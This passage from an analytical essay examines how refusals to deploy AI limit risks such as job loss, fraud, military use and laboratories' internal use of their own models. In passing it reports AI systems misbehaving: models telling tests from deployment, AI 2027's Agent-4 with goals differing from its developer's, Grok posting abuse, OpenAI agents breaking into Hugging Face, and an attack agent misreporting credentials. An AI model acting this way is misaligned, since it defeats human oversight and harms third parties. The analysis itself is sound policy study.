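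Dafoe's account works best over long periods, for large groups such as states, and when competition is fierce. A single town or company can decline to adopt a useful technology for years. Tokugawa Japan faced little threat from abroad and let its firearms fall far behind Europe's over two centuries. When American warships arrived in 1853, its rulers had to catch up.

How long a refusal can last also depends on the size of the advantage that adopters gain. Suppose firms that use an AI system have 10% of a market and everyone else refuses it. If the adopters' sales grow 5% a year relative to the refusers' sales, they need 45 years to reach half the market. At 50% a year, they need between five and six years. But even a large advantage makes no difference if every competitor has to refuse. For example, no terminal under the East and Gulf coast dockworkers' contract can take business from another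 by automating fully, though ports elsewhere might.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that competition often pushes companies to neglect safety, but they argue that governments know how to stop this. They cite the early steamboat, meatpacking and garment industries, where companies could leave workers and customers to bear the cost of accidents. Once regulators made companies pay, competition stopped pushing them to neglect safety. Their main AI example is driverless cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, has done better than Cruise or Uber, and they attribute this partly to its safety. They may be right, but a handful of companies is too few to tell, and Waymo also had an early start and Google's money.

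Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that countries will race to deploy unsafe AI. States raced to build nuclear weapons, but there was no such race for nuclear power, because a country that neglected reactor safety mainly endangered its own people. The comparison is less reassuring for software, since an AI agent running in one country can damage computers in another. Their essay also excludes military AI, where Dafoe's account applies most strongly. The two accounts are mostly compatible, because Dafoe's is about weapons and national power, while Narayanan and Kapoor's is about products that a regulator can inspect.

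Narayanan and Kapoor name social media as one industry where their remedy has worked badly. TikTok's success pushed other companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. Everybody can see which company's car hit someone, but researchers still argue about whether apps contribute to teenage depression. Companies are more likely to keep racing when they deploy AI with harms that are hard to trace to them.

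### Whether deployment comes soon enough

How soon deployment must follow capability for a risk model to hold depends on the harm. Mass unemployment would require many employers to deploy AI, but a laboratory can use a new model for its own research almost as soon as the model exists. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company announced that it wouldn't release the model generally.

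Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread outside the laboratories. They cite a study from August 2024 in which 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They also reviewed about 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques.

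*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from forecasters at AI Futures Project who expect much faster change, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious institutions, when the most aggressive users set the pace. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These figures include doctors who ask a chatbot to check a treatment plan and then decide for themselves. They show that professionals will use an AI assistant without waiting for their employers, but not that hospitals are letting AI make the decisions.

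In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the Substack writer oliviahelens argues instead that Narayanan and Kapoor may be completely right about the speed of adoption, but that slow adoption reflects institutions and is weak evidence about AI. A change that takes decades can still be larger than any before it. That is a fair point about how much AI will eventually matter, though it implies that people will have time to respond.

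The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and notes that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. More than half the population uses it in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Experts disagree about whether the gap between AI's performance in tests and in deployment will close. The report's contributors range from Narayanan and Kapoor to researchers who expect AI to displace people from most of the economy. Better models should close the part of the gap that comes from unreliability, but they would do much less about obstacles such as a union contract or a hospital's fear of being sued.

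### AI 2027 and its authors' later forecasts

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, might build AI that surpasses people at every task. The scenario includes several delays. In mid-2025, AI assistants struggle to find users because they are unreliable and the best ones cost hundreds of dollars a month. In late 2026, procurement rules slow the US Defense Department's use of AI, and a protest against AI in Washington draws 10,000 people.

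These delays hardly affect the plot, because the use that matters most happens inside OpenBrain. By early 2026, its Agent-1 model speeds up the company's progress on algorithms by 50%. By January 2027, Agent-2 has tripled the pace. OpenBrain then keeps Agent-2 from the public, citing its dangers, but continues to use it for the research that makes the next model possible.

It matters who refuses to use AI. For example, suppose a laboratory would need 24 months of ordinary research to reach a dangerous capability, and that using its own AI makes research 1.7 times as fast.

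| Who declines to use the AI | Speed of research | Months to the capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 1.7 | 14 |
| Many customers, leaving less money for chips | 1.5 | 16 |
| The laboratory itself | 1 | 24 |

The 1.5 is a guess, and customers could matter more than the table suggests. In the scenario, OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026 but spends $40 billion on computing, so it needs investors who expect to make money later. If enough customers refused to buy its products, those investors might leave. In a scenario from the Centre for Future Generations, fitting AI into complex business processes takes years and funding also dries up, though the stated causes of the funding loss are geopolitical tension and economic uncertainty.

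The two endings of *AI 2027* diverge when a committee decides whether OpenBrain should keep relying on Agent-4 after researchers find signs that the AI's goals differ from the company's. The committee continues using it in one ending and slows down in the other, so the scenario doesn't assume that somebody who can deploy a system always will.

The forecast is sensitive to the pace of research. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which spans 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later revised the figure to about 75%, which would move the period to roughly August 2027 through December 2028.

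In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their forecast dates forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The research organisation METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with AI responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this estimate, the update calculates that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, a level the scenario reaches five months later. The forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without any AI.

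*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines an earlier milestone similarly. A company has an "Automated Coder" when it would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Both definitions require a real gain to the company, beyond good test results, but they don't require it to fire anybody. A company could reach either milestone and still decline to rely on the system.

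The November forecast is also explicitly conditional on nobody substantially and deliberately slowing AI development. Lifland and colleagues want such a slowdown, starting with an industry-wide pause. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July proposal for the United States and China to agree on a verified slowdown, which would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Anyone who wants an overall probability has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If she thinks a superhuman researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown, and sees a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, her overall figure is 45%.

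### Epoch AI's GATE model

GATE, which Ege Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI published in 2025, is an economic model of automation. In it, investment buys computing power, more computing power lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. This takes time because expanding investment quickly costs more, and users of the model can add friction in moving workers between tasks. But GATE has no separate setting for people who could use AI and decline. Their refusal has to be approximated with another setting, for example by raising the amount of computing power that full automation requires.

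GATE treats tasks as complements, so plenty of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another, and refusals affect output more than their share of tasks suggests. A much simpler calculation shows the effect. Suppose all tasks matter equally, the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and AI makes output unlimited in every task except a share s that people insist on doing themselves. If all workers can move into the refused tasks, total output can rise to 1/s² times its original level. If they can't move, the limit is 1/s times.

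| Share of tasks refused | Limit on output if workers can move | Limit if they can't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 10,000 times the original | 100 times |
| 10% | 100 times | 10 times |
| 50% | 4 times | 2 times |

Friis and Riley classed about 12% of occupations as morally repugnant to automate. If those occupations made up 12% of tasks, output could still grow almost seventyfold without automating them. Refusals on that scale would therefore limit growth without preventing an economic transformation, and most of the change could happen long before the economy neared the limit. A limit on growth is also little evidence of safety, because the AI in the other 88% of tasks could still do harm.

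### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a slower danger without assuming a sudden leap in capability or an AI that seizes power. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less power to object.

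This argument is compatible with delay, because the process it describes could take decades. Refusal is a bigger challenge. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to penalise refusers, since a company that insists on human staff will lose to cheaper rivals and a state that does so may fall behind its neighbours. Their argument therefore relies heavily on the claim that refusers lose, which is subject to all of Dafoe's conditions. Some of their proposed remedies are themselves refusals by public authorities, such as requiring human oversight of critical decisions and restricting AI's ownership of assets.

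Partial refusal would help in proportion to its size. Suppose wage taxes supply 60% of a government's revenue, and AI would cut that to 20% if everybody adopted it. If refusals prevented half of the change, wage taxes would still supply 40%, and the government could hardly ignore a general strike. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, OpenBrain's research would continue even if half the country refused AI.

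### Risks that arise at deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable. They argue that its benefits and risks come mainly from deploying it, so society can worry less about how fast it develops and more about how people use it. One reason they give is that organisations hand over important decisions in stages. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. They see such refusals as one of the main things that keep AI safe.

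That protection depends on early trials being informative. According to Bengio and colleagues, it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real deployment, so a system could behave well in a trial and badly afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. It is unclear whether those methods will improve fast enough.

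The protection also depends on someone stopping the deployment after a failure. The AI Futures Project cites Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025 and posted abuse for hours. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. Answering questions on a social network is very different from running a factory, but the episode shows that even a highly public failure does not necessarily end a deployment.

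The deepest disagreement is about laboratories' use of their own models. The AI Futures Project says laboratories, government and the military are the adopters that matter most to its argument, and that laboratories face few obstacles because they are lightly regulated and very good at using AI. It argues that once they had superintelligence, it could help them overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system can't remove them by improving its own design. Their example is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

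Much therefore depends on whether a very capable system could persuade reluctant institutions to deploy it. Older technologies are a poor guide because none of them could argue for their own adoption. Air traffic control shows how firmly an institution can resist a technology when people are the ones arguing for it.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that misuse is an exception to the argument about slow deployment. The journalist Derek Thompson accepted their view of jobs but not their view of safety, and they answered him in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Slow adoption supports their forecast about jobs, but an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to change its workflow, so they largely accept that attackers will deploy new capabilities quickly. They rely instead on better defences, such as finding software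 flaws first and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They expect restrictions on models to delay attackers by a few months at most, because models that anyone can download follow close behind the best ones.

### Why a safety policy may still start from capability

A government or company can base its safety policy on capability even if it expects most capabilities to go unused for years. Developers can test a model before releasing it, but they can observe deployment only once someone is using the system. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models without waiting for evidence of misuse, because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

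Refusals can also end before safeguards are ready. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, hardly anybody used ChatGPT's slower "thinking" models for nearly a year after OpenAI introduced them. Then GPT-5 began selecting the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. If a safeguard takes 12 months to build and the refusal ends three months after a test detects the capability, a developer that starts work at detection leaves users unprotected for nine months, while one that waits for deployment leaves them unprotected for 12. If the refusal lasts 18 months, the developer that starts at detection finishes the safeguard six months before deployment.

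Building a safeguard early wastes money if the capability is never deployed. Suppose the safeguard costs $10 million and a sudden deployment without it would cost $200 million. Building it early is worthwhile if the chance of such a deployment is above 5%. At 1%, the developer would do better to keep watching. Estimates of how likely people are to refuse a capability therefore determine how much to spend on safeguards before anyone uses it.

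The tests may also miss a dangerous capability if a model behaves differently when it is being tested, and then the policy won't take effect when it should. A capability can pass every threshold and still have no real-world impact. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are developing an early warning system for AI agents, describe its thresholds as necessary but not always sufficient for such impact.

These weaknesses are a reason to match the response to the evidence. More testing and planning cost little and harm nobody if the capability is never deployed. Restricting what a company may sell is a much larger step, and Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for it when the harm is only anticipated and other people would cause it. For example, a medical regulator could start drafting rules for AI prescribing as soon as systems do well in tests, and decide which drugs to allow when the first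 clinic applies.

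## Risks that need many users and risks that need only a few

Refusal to deploy AI protects people better from harms that require many deployers than from harms that require only a few. If 95% of employers decline to replace their staff with AI, most workers keep their jobs, but if the same share of fraudsters decline to use AI, the remaining 5% can still defraud many people.

### The chance that somebody deploys

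Suppose N actors could each deploy a capability, and each independently refuses with probability q. The chance that all refuse is q^N, so the chance that at least one deploys it is 1 − q^N. The table sets q at 95% and compares a harm that happens in full as soon as anyone deploys the capability with a harm that grows in proportion to uptake.

| Number of actors | Chance of a harm that needs one deployer | Average share of a harm proportional to uptake |
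| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% |

If a single deployer can cause a harm, each of 100 actors would have to refuse with a probability of 99.95% to keep the chance of that harm at 5%. A harm that needs several deployers is much easier to prevent. If it happens only when at least ten of the 100 deploy, the chance is about 3% even when each actor refuses with a probability of only 95%.

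The chance of deployment also grows when one actor decides repeatedly. An actor that makes an independent decision each year, with a 95% chance of refusing each time, has a 64% chance of deploying at least once in twenty years.

### When one decision covers everyone

Actors often don't decide independently. If 100 companies depend on one supplier, and the supplier has a 95% chance of refusing to sell, the chance of deployment is 5% however many companies want the product. A law that binds all of them has the same effect. With five independent suppliers, each just as likely to refuse and able to serve the whole market, the chance rises to 23%. N should therefore be the number of independent decisions, which may be far smaller than the number of potential users.

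A shared decision also makes harms that are proportional to uptake less predictable. If 100 employers each have a 5% chance of replacing their staff and decide separately, about five will do so, and a government can plan for that. If one decision covers all 100, the average is still five, but there is a 95% chance that none will and a 5% chance that all will.

Few decision-makers can stop everyone from using a capability. A supplier can stop selling a model but can't recall copies that people have downloaded, and a national law generally applies only within the country. A local ban is enough for some uses, such as driverless taxis, which a city can keep off its own streets whatever other cities do. But a country that bans fraud software does little to protect its residents from attackers abroad.

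### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the same formula to show that well-meaning people can cause this problem. In one of its examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet with aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and cools the planet anyway.

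In their model, every actor cares only about the common good and acts if it estimates the result would be positive. Each estimate is the true value plus a random error. When the true value is negative, most actors realise this and hold back, but one large overestimate is enough for somebody to act. The more actors there are, the larger the biggest overestimate is likely to be. Auctions have a similar problem, since the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

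If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the true value is −1, one actor has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50% with four actors and 82% with ten. If the true value is −2, the chance with ten actors is only 21%. So q varies, because well-meaning actors refuse more reliably when the harm is obvious. The curse is worst for capabilities that are moderately harmful or whose effects are hard to judge.

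The remedy that Bostrom and colleagues propose is a "principle of conformity". Anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias towards action. They describe three ways to do this:

- The actors can share their evidence and reasoning, although this may not produce agreement and may itself spread dangerous information.
- Each actor can assume that it is the most optimistic of the group and go ahead only if the plan still looks good. In one version of the model, two actors should each require an estimated value above 0.54 instead of above zero, and four should require about 1.
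- The actors can leave the decision to a law, an agreed decider or a majority vote, while remaining free to disagree with the result.

In the model, requiring a majority vote makes actors much less likely to go ahead wrongly. With five actors and a true value of −1, the chance of this is 58% if any of them can act alone, but about 3% if three have to agree. Scientists have shown this kind of restraint before. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February.

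Critics object that progress has often depended on people who defied their peers. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* notes that the original paper concedes that history doesn't clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote on the leak among the officials who had access to them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They add that pressure to obey authority was once so strong that the curse may have usefully offset it, and that this pressure is probably weaker in science today. They don't count the good and bad cases, so the historical question remains open.

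Their remedy also has two limits that matter for AI. Deferring to national laws shifts the problem to countries, because the most optimistic country will then be the one that permits the technology. And the principle can influence only people who care about the common good. It won't guide a thief, though it might guide a laboratory deciding whether to publish a weakness in encryption.

### Sorting the main risks

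| Risk | Deployers needed | Whose refusal matters most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Job loss | Many employers | Employers and their customers |
| Dependence on AI | Many users | Users and the institutions they work for |
| Fraud and cyberattack | One person or a small group | Suppliers of the AI |
| Military use | A few states | Those states, and sometimes their suppliers |
| AI that speeds up AI research | One developer | The developer, or a government with power over it |

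Mass job loss needs wide uptake among either employers or customers, because an employer that declines AI keeps its own staff, at least for a while, unless its customers go elsewhere. In a market that one company can serve alone, a single adopter could be enough if customers switch to it. For example, one cheap translation service could put thousands of translators out of work even if every other agency refused to use AI, but only if those agencies' customers switched.

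Dependence on AI also grows with use. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. When the doctors worked without it, they found at least one precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the AI was introduced. The study compared two periods, so something else may have caused the drop, but doctors who never used the AI couldn't have lost skill in this way. Gradual disempowerment also requires wide use, because people lose their bargaining power only as AI replaces large numbers of them.

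Surveillance is harder to classify because some of its risks need many users and others need only a few. One small company, Clearview, was enough to give police a face search tool, but strangers on a train will lose their anonymity only if many passengers wear face-recognition glasses.

### Fraud and cyberattack

Most people's refusal to use AI for crime gives almost no protection against the few who do. In a country with 50 million adults, if 99.99% would never use AI for fraud, 5,000 would, and the others' refusal doesn't limit what those 5,000 can do. Total losses still rise with the number of fraudsters, but AI can let each of them reach more victims.

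In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call with AI-generated imitations of colleagues. The fraud worked regardless of what the other employees thought of AI. In a 2024 experiment with 101 people, Fred Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of people sent personalised emails that AI had written and sent automatically clicked a link, compared with 12% of those sent generic junk mail. Emails by human experts did equally well, so AI's main advantage for a criminal is that it saves the expert's time.

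Anthropic reported in August 2025 that a single criminal had used its coding agent to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it described an attack on about 30 targets by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government, and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the AI sometimes reported finding login details that didn't work.

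These cases show how few users an attack needs and why suppliers' decisions matter more than the public's, although they can't show what share of crime involves AI. Anthropic banned the accounts involved, but only after the attacks had begun, and it can't ban anyone from using a model that runs on their own computer.

### Military use

Military harm can depend on the decisions of just a few states, because only a few can build or buy the most capable systems and other countries have to live with the consequences. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The resolution arranged further talks and banned nothing, so voting for it committed a state to very little. Russia, which has one of the world's largest armed forces, voted against it. US policy permits autonomous weapons but requires designs that allow "appropriate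 levels of human judgment over the use of force".

States also react to one another. If two rivals each have a 95% chance of refusing a weapon and decide independently, the chance that both deploy it is 0.25%. If a state that would otherwise refuse has an 80% chance of deploying the weapon once its rival does, the chance that both deploy it rises to almost 8%. This dependence can also help. Two states that are each willing to give up the weapon if the other does need to negotiate only one agreement, although they may struggle to check that the other is keeping it.

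Suppliers can also refuse to allow some uses. In February 2026 the US Defense Department pressed Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said the agreement contained similar limits.

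Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly because, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, current models weren't reliable enough for them. To that extent, it wasn't withholding a capability that worked. The dispute also shows how little one supplier can do alone. The two companies' refusals reinforce each other if OpenAI's limits hold, but otherwise the department can get from OpenAI what Anthropic wouldn't provide.

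### Developers' use of their own models

Developers increasingly use their own models for research, sometimes before customers can buy them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, says that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. Spending on agents had risen steeply from late July. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guesses that employees got access at that time to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

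In a November report, OpenAI estimated how often agents could complete, without human help, research tasks assigned by staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results.

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing the code that runs finished models for users (25%). Some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks, since the mix of tasks changed (The Rundown AI, *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks*, 2026). Researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. According to OpenAI's September report, people set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

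According to Anthropic figures reported by The Rundown AI, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad instruction, under human supervision. Claude supplied some of the ratings used to calculate the figure.

METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and progress on messier work may be slower.

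Outsiders can't easily object to internal use because they see little of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but thinks they may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

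Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The agents were working for OpenAI, so customers could not have prevented the break-in by declining to use its products.

OpenAI then paused one type of training, reinforcement learning, on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra models to more secure computers because they might have critical hacking skills. Over the next week, the computing power used for this training on Astra models fell by 59%, but other models used about 85% of the computing power this freed, so total use hardly changed. A restriction on one model can therefore shift work to another even within one company, although here the work moved to models that OpenAI considered less dangerous.

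A laboratory that stops using AI for research may lose its lead without stopping its rivals. Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down in September, in the middle of the period METR was studying. If five laboratories each had a 95% chance of refusing, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one went ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic are both going ahead, so q for this use is close to zero.

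Willison suggests a rule under which the laboratory with the best model may not use it to develop frontier AI, but everyone else may. Only one laboratory at a time would have to refrain from using its model this way. But two well-matched laboratories could still take turns in the lead. The one behind could use the leader's model to overtake it, and the old leader could then do the same.

### Harm from leaving useful tools unused

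Declining a tool can also cause harm, especially when the people who decline it are defending themselves against people who use one. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When everyone must agree, the most pessimistic party decides, and one mistaken veto can stop a good plan.

Suppose a hospital needs approval from its managers, lawyers, technicians, insurer and staff council before it can use AI to watch its network for intruders. If each independently agrees 80% of the time, all five agree only 33% of the time, while an attacker doesn't need anyone's approval.

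Attackers' use of AI can also make a defensive system worth buying when it wasn't before. Suppose a bank loses $10 million a year to fraud, and a detection system that costs $6 million a year would halve the losses. The bank is right to decline, because the system would save it only $5 million. If criminals then use AI to raise the losses to $16 million, the system would save $8 million, and declining it costs the bank $2 million a year. But if the bank can pass the losses on to its customers, it may still have no reason to buy the system.

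In medicine, the harm from not using AI is roughly proportional to the number of patients who go without it. Kristina Lång and colleagues ran a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening with more than 100,000 women. Radiologists working with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual method. A region that screened 100,000 women without the AI would miss about 140 cancers that it could have found. Some of them might never have caused harm, and the trial hasn't shown that the AI saves lives.

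These benefits don't justify adopting every defensive tool. A faulty tool can shut down a hospital's network. If every hospital buys the same one, an attacker who defeats it can get into all their networks. A program that finds software flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so a supplier that withholds it from everyone keeps it from both. Giving selected defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, helps only if they repair their systems before attackers get something similar.
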